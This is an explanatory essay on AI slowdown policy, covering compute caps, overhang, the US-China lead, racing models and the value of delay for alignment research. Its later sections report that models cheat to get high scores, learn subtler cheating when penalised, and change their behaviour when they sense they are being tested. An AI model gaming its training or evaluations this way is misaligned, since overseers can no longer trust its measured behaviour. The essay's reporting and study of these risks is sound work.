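Estimates of *a* vary widely. Epoch AI lists two by Ho and colleagues, 3 in 2024 and 6 in 2025, and its own writer guesses about 10. The highest come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on international limits to AI development.

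| Estimate | Efficiency growth a year | Time until the capability fits under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Epoch AI's guess | 10-fold | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | about 60-fold | 7 months |

Even the single guess of 10 has an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The cap would stay useful for 40 months at 2 and 7 months at 50.

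Much of the disagreement is about what to count. The estimate of 3 covers only pretraining, for models from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's figures cover 2023 to 2025 and include the later stages of training, where much of the recent progress happened. MIRI tracked the smallest training run that had reached each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index. Most of the resulting trend lines rest on between two and eight models, and one of them falls 30,000-fold a year, which pulls up the average. A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the results depend too much on small choices of method, but still forecast that the compute needed for one score would fall about 13-fold in a year.

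MIRI also measures catch-up, meaning how few resources a later developer needs to match an existing model. That developer knows the goal is reachable and can often distil the stronger model. Under a worldwide cap there is no stronger model to distil, so the slower rates seem the better guide. If one country caps its developers while others train larger models, the faster rates are more relevant.

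Some of the measured progress also came from larger training runs. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer needed about 6 times less compute in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. A cap on run size would stop such gains from growing.

### Whether a cap slows the algorithms too

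Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, calculated how much compute researchers used in the paper introducing each of 36 innovations in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap that limited everyone to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and to eight H100 chips at once. A quarter used almost no operations, because they only rearranged calculations without changing the result. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

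The method leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything that closed companies keep secret. But researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully. The compute used to develop a typical innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a fixed cap would block more innovations over time.

Half of the innovations may also account for much less than half of the progress. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that some advances need little compute and could keep improving models below any threshold. But an Epoch AI article that reviewed past advances found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If a cap halves the yearly growth of efficiency on a log scale, from 6-fold to about 2.4-fold, the capability in the example takes 31 months to fit under the cap instead of 15.

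A government could lower the cap as algorithms improve. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes an international moratorium on the largest training runs, warns that efficiency gains could make a compute threshold unworkable. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest that an expert panel revise the limit whenever a model reaches a known test score with less compute than before.

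If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a cap of 10²⁷ operations would have to drop to about 3 × 10²⁵ after two years to keep the same capability out of reach. With 60-fold growth, it would have to drop to about 3 × 10²³. Each reduction would make the cap apply to more developers, and their number would grow even if the cap stayed fixed. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would probably need its limits on research too to restrain AI for more than a few months.

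### Compute overhang

During a pause in training, factories keep making chips, and researchers keep collecting data and ideas. The compute that builds up is called a compute overhang, and developers can use it to progress faster once the pause ends.

The best-known pause proposal came in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked developers not to train anything more powerful for six months. No leading developer paused. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that such a pause would have come too early. Preparation is most useful in a critical window, when models are close to a dangerous capability and researchers can study the danger directly. A pause that ends before this window only delays it, and developers may then pass through it faster than they would have without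 the pause, because they have more chips and better methods.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a formula for how much of the delay from a pause remains. It uses the AI Futures Project's guess that AI would take 18 months to go from the Automated Coder to TED-AI. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a developer's research capacity doubles every year. If its first year of research counts as 1 unit, its second year counts as 2.

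1. Without a pause, the developer completes 2^(*t*/12) − 1 units in *t* months. Reaching TED-AI in 18 months therefore takes 1.83 units.
2. A 12-month pause at the start costs it the first unit. By month *t* it has completed only 2^(*t*/12) − 2.
3. It reaches 1.83 units after 23.2 months, so about 5 of the 12 months remain.

By the same formula, the pause causes a delay of about 9 months for a milestone that was 6 months away, but only 2 months for one that was 36 months away.

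Gan's scenario, whose inputs are assumptions rather than estimates, also quantifies felipecalerof's argument. Without a pause, AI covers the second half of the distance to TED-AI in 2.9 months. After a year's pause at the start, it covers the second half in 2.1 months, which gives people about a quarter less time. If the pause began at the halfway point instead, the second half would last about 13.5 months, but nobody can tell in advance exactly where the critical window begins.

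The overhang argument has good replies. felipecalerof accepts that over several years, lower demand for AI chips would slow investment in better ones. In Gan's scenario, if compute doubled instead of quadrupling during the pause year, about 8 of the 12 months of delay would remain.

Chips also can't make up for all the learning lost in a pause. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, would not have worked at the size of GPT-2, so a pause on large runs also delays ideas that only large runs can test. After the pause, developers still need weeks or months to train each new model and learn from it. Gan's formula leaves this out, which makes the remaining delay look too short. It also leaves out ideas that pile up during a pause, which makes the delay look too long.

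A long pause also becomes harder to enforce. A related model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader. If both paused for two years while their compute kept growing, a rival that then secretly resumed would need only 5.7 months. The gap in capability would be the same, but the leader would have about half as long to notice and respond.

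### Work that moves elsewhere

Developers can also do the same work in a form that the rule doesn't cover. If they recover half of the lost progress this way, a year at half speed produces a delay of three months instead of six.

The work can often stay inside the company. felipecalerof estimates that the final training run uses only about a tenth of a developer's R&D compute, though this is based mainly on one company in one year. A limit on the size of single runs would leave the rest free for experiments. A developer can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem, which a training cap doesn't cover.

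Developers could also get around a cap by distributing a training run across many small clusters that are each within the rules. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such a run would produce. The memory limit would be easier to enforce, since a skilled developer could probably hide the traffic.

Company-wide caps give companies a reason to split up. Suppose a cap leaves a company a tenth of its research compute, and it then splits into three companies that share their results and each get the same cap. Together they have three tenths, so the cut is 3.3-fold instead of tenfold. With Gan's square-root rule, the slowdown falls from 3.2-fold to 1.8-fold. felipecalerof would treat related companies as one and count all compute that a company controls or pays for if the output helps its research. A separate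 limit on single training runs would help if companies evade the cap, because one enormous run is harder to pass off as customer service than thousands of small experiments.

The work can also move to other companies or countries. A company-wide cap affects only the largest developers at first, so smaller ones can catch up with the help of published research. Researchers might move to a country that refuses to cooperate. *The Closing Window* notes that few people can advance frontier AI, so other governments would probably notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme. This safeguard would weaken once AI systems could do the research themselves.

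### Two measures at once

Whether two delays add up depends on what each measure limits. In Gan's model of a single developer, the speed of progress is

speed = productivity of the research model × √(share of compute for research × total compute)

Chip limits reduce total compute, quotas reduce the share used for research, and rules against using the newest models in research reduce the productivity term. When measures reduce different terms, their slowdowns multiply. When they limit the same quantity, only the stricter one has an effect. If a chip limit would cut a developer's research compute from 100 units to 50, but a cap allows only 40, the developer has 40 units with or without the chip limit.

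The table shows how delays combine in simple cases, ignoring any overhang after a stop.

| Two measures | Delay from each alone | Delay together |
|---|---|---|
| Complete three-month stops, one after the other | 3 and 3 months | 6 months |
| The same stops at the same time | 3 and 3 months | 3 months |
| Slowdowns of 2-fold and 3-fold through different terms, over progress that would take 12 months | 12 and 24 months | 60 months |
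| The same slowdowns for one year only | 6 and 8 months | 10 months |
| Lasting cuts of 2-fold and 6-fold in research compute that still grows fivefold a year | at most 5 and 13 months | at most 19 months |

The two slowdowns multiply to 6-fold in both the third and fourth rows. Over a fixed amount of progress, the combined delay is far more than the sum of the separate delays, but a measure that lasts one year cannot delay progress by more than a year. In the last row, the cuts multiply to 12-fold, but the delays add up (apart from rounding) because growing compute makes up for each cut in a fixed number of months.

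Even measures that act on different terms can weaken each other. Suppose a rule that research models must be nine months old puts them behind the frontier by a fifth of the distance from the Automated Coder to TED-AI. In Gan's scenario, this slows research about 1.6-fold. If a quota also halves the speed of progress, a nine-month-old model is behind by only about an eighth of that distance, and the age rule slows research about 1.3-fold. Together, the two measures slow research about 2.6-fold instead of 3.2-fold.

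### Caps that rise

A cap that rises slowly lets developers use some of their new chips as they arrive, so fewer build up. Suppose training compute would grow fivefold a year without a cap, and software efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year with or without one. The table compares two caps that start at the size of today's largest training run and end after two years.

| Cap | Delay after two years | Possible jump in run size when the cap ends |
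|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 13 months | 25-fold |
| Doubling every year | 8 months | 6-fold |

The rising cap gains less time at first, but it leaves developers with less catching up to do when it ends and less reason to break the rule while it lasts.

A rising cap can also follow a pause and preserve the time the pause gained. In Gan's scenario, a developer normally spends half of its compute on capabilities research, and its total compute quadruples during a year's pause. If it may then use only an eighth of its compute for that research, it resumes with as much research compute as it had when the pause began. As its compute grows, it repeats the original schedule 12 months late, so the full 12-month delay remains instead of 5 months. The other three eighths that it would normally spend on capabilities can go to safety research or customers. Any better algorithms found during the pause would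 still shorten the delay.

An announced end date encourages developers to buy chips, prepare data and plan a very large run for that day. felipecalerof would instead tighten or loosen the limits as evidence about the danger comes in, and keep them until further preparation brought little benefit. Without a known date, investors would have less reason to pay for chips that might stand idle. But officials may keep a limit long after it has stopped being useful, and felipecalerof also worries that a government with the power to slow AI would use it when another tool would work better.

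## When only the leader slows down

A rule that binds only the leading developer delays the frontier until an unrestricted rival catches up. After that, the rival reaches each new capability first, and slowing the leader further adds no delay. The longest possible delay therefore depends on how far behind the nearest unrestricted rival is. For American regulation, that rival is probably Chinese. A leader that uses up its lead early also has less left when its models become more dangerous.

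### How soon the follower catches up

The effect of a slowdown by the leader alone depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader. A simple model of this effect measures capability in months of normal American progress, so American companies normally gain one month every month. Chinese AI models are about 6.5 months behind. Based on the 16-fold difference in compute, IFP estimates that they would be about 13 months behind without distillation.

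The model has three parts:

- The leader moves at speed *s*, where 1 is normal and 0 is a halt.
- The follower's own position is where its compute and ideas alone would put it. It starts 13 months behind the leader and gains one month every month.
- Fast-following closes half of the distance between the follower's own position and the leader.

After *t* months, the leader is *d* = (1 − *s*)*t* months behind its original schedule, and *d* is the delay. The follower's own position is then 13 − *d* months behind the leader, and fast-following closes half of that:

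gap = (13 − *d*)/2

If the follower's progress did not depend on the leader, the follower would already be only 6.5 months behind, and the gap would be 6.5 − *d* months.

| Leader's speed | Catch-up if the follower owes nothing to the leader | Catch-up with fast-following | Follower's speed with fast-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halted | 6.5 months | 13 months | half |
| Half | 13 months | 26 months | three quarters |
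| 90% | 65 months | 130 months | 95% |

Fast-following doubles the time the follower takes to catch up, because the follower slows down too. A gentler slowdown lasts longer but doesn't delay the frontier any further. When the follower catches up, the delay is 13 months with fast-following and 6.5 months without it, regardless of the leader's speed.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, although it put the raw lead at only 4 to 8 months. That fits the estimate that includes fast-following, but the agreement is weak support because both estimates rest on similar reasoning about distillation.

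Few governments would let the lead fall to zero. To stay three months ahead, the leader could delay by at most 7 months with fast-following, or 3.5 months without it. If it halts for six months early on, the gap shrinks to 3.5 months, and it can delay only one more month later. The leader would probably regain part of its lead, because a leader with many more chips can make up lost progress after a pause.

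### Limits on inputs and holds on releases

ChinaTalk concluded in December 2026 that limits on companies' compute or on AI-assisted research would erase a good part of the American lead over China but probably not all of it. It also concluded that longer waits before public release would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it. That would strengthen the case for American regulation without an agreement with China.

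Compute quotas shrink the lead less than the table suggests, because a fixed quota causes only a limited delay. Suppose a quota cuts American research compute sixfold while Chinese research compute stays on its path. The ratio of American to Chinese compute falls from 16 to about 2.7. At 3.25 months per doubling, the lead from compute alone falls from 13 months to 4.6, or to 2.3 if distillation still closes half the gap. The lead then stays constant as long as American and Chinese compute grow at the same rate. A government that kept tightening the quota would eventually eliminate it.

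A waiting period would set the leader back less. Lifland estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months. Chinese companies would then be 4 to 5 months behind if they are fast-following American models, but only 1.5 to 3 months behind if their progress doesn't depend on those models. Lifland's model also holds the follower's speed constant. A Chinese developer whose models were good enough to speed up research would face no waiting period, so its speed could rise while the Americans waited.

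A release hold works differently because the follower can copy only what it can see. Suppose American companies hold every model six months longer than now, while their internal progress continues. Chinese companies then close half the distance to the public frontier instead of the internal one. On their own, they would be 13 months behind the internal frontier. The public frontier is 6 months behind it, so closing half the distance leaves them 9.5 months behind the internal frontier, three months more than before. But they would trail the best public American models by only 3.5 months, so China would seem to be catching up on published benchmarks.

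The hold would widen the true gap less if Chinese companies also learn from stolen secrets or conversations with American researchers. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue under a slowdown, but not necessarily to Chinese ones.

### How much China depends on American progress

Even if the true lead is two months longer than release dates indicate, as ChinaTalk suggests, the leader doesn't necessarily have two more months in which to slow down. The estimate that Chinese developers would be 13 months behind on their own comes from a compute ratio, so a longer lead doesn't change it. If Chinese models are really 8.5 months behind, fast-following recovers only 4.5 of those 13 months, and slowing the leader slows them less. A halted leader would still lose its lead after about 13 months. The time a halt would take to erase the lead therefore depends on how far behind Chinese developers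 would be on their own.

That number could be too low. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another's slipstream, because Chinese companies gain from more than distillation. A company that waits some months can also buy the datasets and training environments that American labs used, for perhaps a tenth of the price, and spend the savings elsewhere.

The number could also be too high. Beren's view that American outputs are not the main driver of Chinese progress implies a figure much closer to 6.5 months, as does a smaller compute advantage. A fivefold ratio, for example, gives a lead of 7.5 months from compute alone.

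China could also improve its position by concentrating its chips. In an earlier article, the AI Futures Project estimated that OpenAI had 5 to 10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China put 10% of the world's advanced compute into a single national project, it could match OpenAI's whole stock, and could catch up or even lead while American compute stayed divided among several companies. An American slowdown might give Beijing a reason to try, although competing Chinese companies would have to give up their chips.

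It is also unclear whether defences against distillation will hold. ChinaTalk reports that OpenAI's testers used to recover a model's hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. But a grey market of "transfer stations" resells access to Claude in China, and some resellers also sell their users' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved greatly when trained on these reconstructions.

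If the defences did work perfectly, the gap would grow from 6.5 months to 13. A halted leader would still lose its lead after 13 months, because the follower would now move at its own full speed. But the defences would help a leader that wants to keep a margin. To stay three months ahead, it could delay by 10 months instead of 7.

### Whether a year is enough

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead is "nowhere near that long", so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. The AI Futures Project expects domestic measures to gain "at most a year or so" if China doesn't slow down, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

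Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, without waiting for a treaty. The pause would partly serve to show China that the United States is serious, and negotiations would follow. If talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

This is compatible with ChinaTalk's analysis, which is about whether the United States can slow down without losing its lead, while Lifland asks whether the time gained would be enough to make superintelligence safe. Even at the favourable end, the model gives 13 months, near the lower end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for.

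The prospects for an agreement are uncertain. According to the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". In the episode, policy researcher Kendra Schaefer argues that Beijing takes AI risk seriously and plans a good deal of regulation, but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem.

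Much ordinary safety regulation needs no such agreement because it would slow the leader so little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2%. If that means 2% less effective compute, and effective compute doubles every 3.25 months, the lead shrinks by about three days. The post adds that most people who want a complete pause want one that includes China.

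### One company or all of them

A company that slows down alone has a much shorter lead to use, because its nearest American rival may be only a few months behind. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three equal companies moving from the Automated Coder to TED-AI. As in his earlier scenario, each puts half of its compute into capabilities research and the transition takes 18 months. The chance of a catastrophe is 75%, a figure from an example by the AI Futures Project.

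Gan then restricts one company's research and calculates how the other two respond. The table shows the delays given by his formula for arrival dates, both for this restriction and for a rule that sets the same research share for all three companies.

| Share of compute allowed for research | Rivals' share if one company is restricted | Frontier delay, one company | Frontier delay, all three | Chance of catastrophe, one company | Chance of catastrophe, all three |
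|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 2 weeks | 10 months | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 3 weeks | 15 months | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 2 months | 51 months | 57% | 6% |

Even if one company almost stops its research, the frontier is delayed by only two months. That delay comes entirely from its rivals choosing to do somewhat less research too. If the commercial prize were smaller, a slight slowdown by one company would make its rivals speed up instead.

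Two incentives keep the companies racing. Each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, since a catastrophe would also destroy the other two. Each month of head start also improves a company's odds of winning the prize for commercial leadership. In Gan's baseline, a company one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning it. Under a common rule no company gains a head start, so their joint interest favours a much slower pace. The journey is also shorter when there are more companies, taking about 28 months with two and under 15 with four.

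The model's result follows partly from its assumptions. Gan chose the effect of a head start so that racing companies would put exactly 50% of their compute into research, and a baseline risk of 25% shrinks the gap between racing and a common rule from 69 percentage points to 21. The model also fails to reproduce the 50% share when a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. But the general point doesn't depend on these numbers, because the other companies can still reach the milestone first when one stops.

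In the White House Accord of September 2026, six companies promised safety controls and audits. Gan expects the accord to slow them little because it sets no limit on speed. A rule that covers every company would probably have to come from government, since companies that agree among themselves to slow down could face problems under competition law.

### What a narrower lead does to caution

Using up the lead could also make the remaining race more dangerous. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can skimp on safety to finish first. Each team has a capability, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes as how quickly it could develop the technology without precautions. Each team also chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the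 winner's safety level.

A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0, so *e* measures enmity. Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The safety level *s* that the leader can afford follows in three steps:

1. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it.
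2. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
3. The runner-up stays back as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

In this model, the leader's safety level is therefore proportional to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20% chance of disaster. If the leader slows down and its lead halves to 0.2, its safety level falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%.

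But in that model, the teams choose only once, and AI does not become safer with time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. Danger begins when the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. The leader may then benefit from pausing until its rival catches up, after which both advance only as fast as safety research does.

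Whether a slowdown by the leader alone works depends on what the rival does after catching up. In one example, the leader is slightly ahead and exactly at the limit of what is safe. If the rival will also hold back once the firms are level, the leader's restraint leads to permanent safety. If the rival always races, the slowdown only loses the lead. Slowing until the firms are level and then racing again earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing immediately.

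Which outcomes are stable depends on how dangerous racing is. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible development, α how strongly a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β how strongly it falls with its rival's. Mutual restraint can be stable if the danger is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), and racing can be stable if it is at most (1 − *g*)α. In the example these limits are 0.5 and 1 and the danger is 0.9, so either outcome can be stable. Faster safety research lowers both limits, which favours restraint.

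In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to what their opponents had done before, whereas Armstrong's careful leader and desperate runner-up consider only how close the race is. A leader that let itself be overtaken might therefore become more reckless than it was when ahead. The players were not running companies, though, and had no board or regulator to answer to.

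The models also differ on whether rivals should know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information increases the danger, whereas *Information in risky technology races* finds that public knowledge seems beneficial, at least in the early, uncertain stages. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint is stable only if internal models become visible to rivals soon enough. This counts against release holds, which might preserve the American lead but would also hide more of it from the rivals whose restraint the United States wants.

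### When slowing the follower helps

Slowing the follower lets the leader pause for longer without losing its lead. New American chip rules in late 2026 targeted China's rented and smuggled compute. According to IFP figures in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, rented foreign compute makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. If China lost all of both, its compute would fall by about 45%, or 0.86 doublings. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would set China back nearly three months, and the leader could halt for about 16 months instead of 13.

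The actual effect will probably be smaller. Tencent has said its model training will slow, but the largest Chinese companies have stockpiled Nvidia chips, and middlemen may rent compute in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Beijing could also let in H200s reportedly sitting in Hong Kong.

A longer lead becomes a delay only if the leader uses it to slow down. In Armstrong's model, the lead that improves safety is the lead over the runner-up, and for an American company the runner-up is usually another American company. Controls on China don't change that lead, or the incentives in Gan's model, which come from competition among the companies at the frontier. Without a rule for the whole American industry, companies would most likely keep racing each other at the same speed, however far behind China was.

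Political leaders may not want to use their country's lead to slow down either. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and found that nobody had a clear answer. She argues that without one, "get ahead first" could permanently block limits on speed. Some of the fear of China comes from advantages that matter little in a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into useful compute. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Overestimating a rival may also lead a developer to invest too much in capability and too little in safety, according to *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024).

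Racing to build a lead can also reduce the time for safety research that the lead was meant to provide. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time for this research at each level of capability and draws people and AI systems away from it. Racing doesn't guarantee a longer lead either. While American companies have weak security, China might steal a powerful model soon after they build it. The AI Futures Project thinks the companies could have a larger lead when they reach superhuman AI if they slow down while improving security.

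The project's proposed risk limit would tie the pace of AI development to what China does. The government would start with the level of risk that the United States could achieve alone, then tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules or relax it if China sped up.

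## What alignment research gains from extra months

Most people who want to delay dangerous AI want the time for alignment research. How much that research gains depends on who does the work, which models they can study and how much computing power they have.

### What developers must know, and when

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) defines safety progress as the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in his own name. Alignment progress, in this sense, means learning what developers must know to build a given capability safely. A developer selling a chatbot needs to know how to make it refuse dangerous requests. Before letting an AI system run research with little human review, the developer also needs to know whether the system would sabotage the work.

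The requirements therefore rise with each new level of capability. Carlsmith argues that developers need enough time at every stage to make the next stage's models safe. He thinks it is misleading to imagine that researchers solve the problem during a single pause and the race then resumes as before. He wants restraint to apply again at each new level, with a way to approve the next step once it is safe enough.

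Alignment progress is better measured by the amount of relevant research that people and AI systems complete between one level of capability and the next than by calendar months. A few hundred people may produce much less useful knowledge in a month of studying today's models than in a month of studying more dangerous models with the help of capable AI assistants.

### People and work that cannot be split

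Carlsmith calls human alignment researchers "extremely scarce and slow". A company can add more by reassigning staff. Anthropic is doing this with more than 100 people, though some of them will work on security and the rest may need time to learn the field.

The growth of the alignment field gives no reason to prefer a late delay to an early one for a given milestone. The number of human researchers depends on the date, and a three-month delay moves the milestone back by three months whether it happens next month or in two years. If 1,000 people are working on alignment when the milestone would have arrived, either delay adds about 3,000 researcher-months before it.

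Extra people also help only with work that they can share out. A hundred researchers can test a hundred versions of a training method at the same time, which is parallel work. Sequential work has to happen in order, for example when a researcher needs the result of one experiment to design the next. Suppose a project needs *S* months of sequential steps and *P* researcher-months of work that people can split up. With *N* researchers, it takes:

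*S* + *P*/*N* months

If *S* is 12 and *P* is 1,200, then 100 researchers finish in 24 months, 200 in 18 and 10,000 in just over 12. Beyond that point, hiring more people barely shortens the project, and only a later milestone gives it more time. AI systems doing the research face the same limit. They might think faster than people and so shorten the reasoning steps, but they still have to wait for training runs to finish.

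A few months' delay does very little for the longest sequential plans. Carlsmith reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI don't think people at today's level of intelligence can solve alignment. They would use a long pause to raise human intelligence and then have the enhanced people do the research. Carlsmith expects most ways of doing this to take more than a decade, because researchers would have to develop the technique, create the enhanced people and wait for them to do the work.

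One faster route might be to emulate a human brain on a computer. Carlsmith cites a 2025 estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on this, so adding many more could make a big difference. AI could also speed it up, but he expects capable automated alignment researchers to arrive sooner, because brain emulation depends on slow biological experiments.

Theoretical work on alignment may also depend more on time than on the number of researchers. Paul Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely. He puts the plan's chance of success closer to 10% than 50%, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

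### Models and computing power to study them with

Some problems appear only in capable models. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano argued that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Researchers could hardly have studied this in models too weak to cheat cleverly.

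This means a careful company loses something by dropping out of the race. Carlsmith notes that such a company could spend more of its resources on safety and share the results with everyone, but it would fall behind the frontier. Its researchers would then study older models unless competitors gave them access to newer ones.

An industry-wide halt has a milder version of this problem. Everyone can study the best existing models for longer, but researchers probably learn less from each additional month with the same models. Carlsmith expects the first few years of a slowdown to be the most valuable for alignment because researchers would solve the easiest problems first.

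The AI Futures Project points out that some safety research needs a lot of compute, either for experiments done in advance or for monitoring models while they run. Compute quotas can provide more of it by raising safety research's share of compute and by delaying the next milestone. Suppose a company spends 5% of its compute on safety research, and a quota raises that to 25% while also doubling the time to the next milestone. Even if the company buys no more chips, safety research gets ten times as much compute before the milestone, with a factor of five from the larger share and a factor of two from the delay. A small team may not be able to use that much compute well, so the gain would be larger if AI systems did much of the research.

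### Research by AI systems

Automated alignment research means having AI systems do some or all of the work of making later systems safe. Carlsmith considers it very important because human researchers are so scarce, but he stresses that time would still matter if AI did nearly all the work. A slowdown rule would have to leave these systems enough compute and let them be capable enough to be useful, so banning all use of advanced models in research would remove most of the benefit.

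BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's view that mathematics, sped up by AI, made more progress in October 2026 than in the previous decade. He thinks machine learning could see similar gains, although it is messier and more limited by compute.

Alignment research may be hard to automate because its results are hard to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but when a new training method makes a model behave better on tests, the model may have become safer, or it may only have learned what the testers want to see. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano says that AI systems can become aware that someone is testing them, and already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for.

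He also expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to review other AI. This is circular for alignment research, because the reviewing models would already have to be trustworthy. Developers might get around the problem by starting with models they understand fairly well and using them to check slightly stronger ones, but each step would take time.

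In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said that fixing the ways models cheat and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems work out the solution while they are rapidly improving themselves. If that is the plan, a delay that lengthens this period is especially valuable, because the period could be short.

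### Why later months can be worth more

The AI Futures Project prefers to gain time late in the process, partly because more capable AI could then do more of the alignment research. The models that researchers study at that stage are also more similar to the dangerous ones, so more of the findings should still apply.

The table compares a three-month hold now with one just before a dangerous milestone. During each hold, companies stop improving capabilities but alignment research continues. The inputs are invented for illustration, and the number of human researchers is the same in both cases.

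| | Hold now | Hold just before the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Human alignment researchers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Output per researcher with AI help | 1.5 times | 5 times |
| Share of findings that apply to the dangerous models | 50% | 80% |
| Useful research gained, in researcher-months | 2,250 | 12,000 |
| The same, if only a fifth of the extra output from AI is sound | 1,650 | 4,320 |

With these inputs, the late hold gains more than five times as much research as the early one. The ratio falls to about 2.6 if most of AI's extra output turns out to be wrong or impossible to check. For a project that researchers could start today and that is limited by steps that must be done in order, the two holds are worth about the same, because each gives the project three more months before the milestone.

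The early hold could also lose more of its value, because developers would have longer to make up the lost time before the milestone.

The main weakness of a constant compute quota is that it adds most of its time at low levels of capability, when each month is worth less. In the earlier example, a quota doubles an early stage of 12 months and a later one of 4 months. With the inputs in the table, a month is worth 750 researcher-months of useful research in the early stage and 4,000 in the later stage.

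| Stage | Months added | Useful research added |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 12 | 9,000 researcher-months |
| Late | 4 | 16,000 researcher-months |
| Total | 16 | 25,000 researcher-months |

Three quarters of the added months produce only about a third of the added research. If all 16 months came in the later stage, they would add 64,000 researcher-months, about two and a half times as much. The number of months a quota adds can therefore overstate its value, at least for alignment research. A government could do better by starting with a loose quota and tightening it as models become more capable, if it is still able to by then.

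The AI Futures Project mentions one reason to value the early months more. If companies can't protect their models from theft or distillation, staying longer at lower capability levels limits what competitors can take.

### The case for slowing down now

Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, mainly because they may not be able to slow down later. Companies and governments need good security, governance and risk management before they can stop when it matters, but they don't have these yet, and building them takes time. Carlsmith similarly thinks there is a strong case for "building the brakes", so that people can restrain AI if they get better evidence that they need to.

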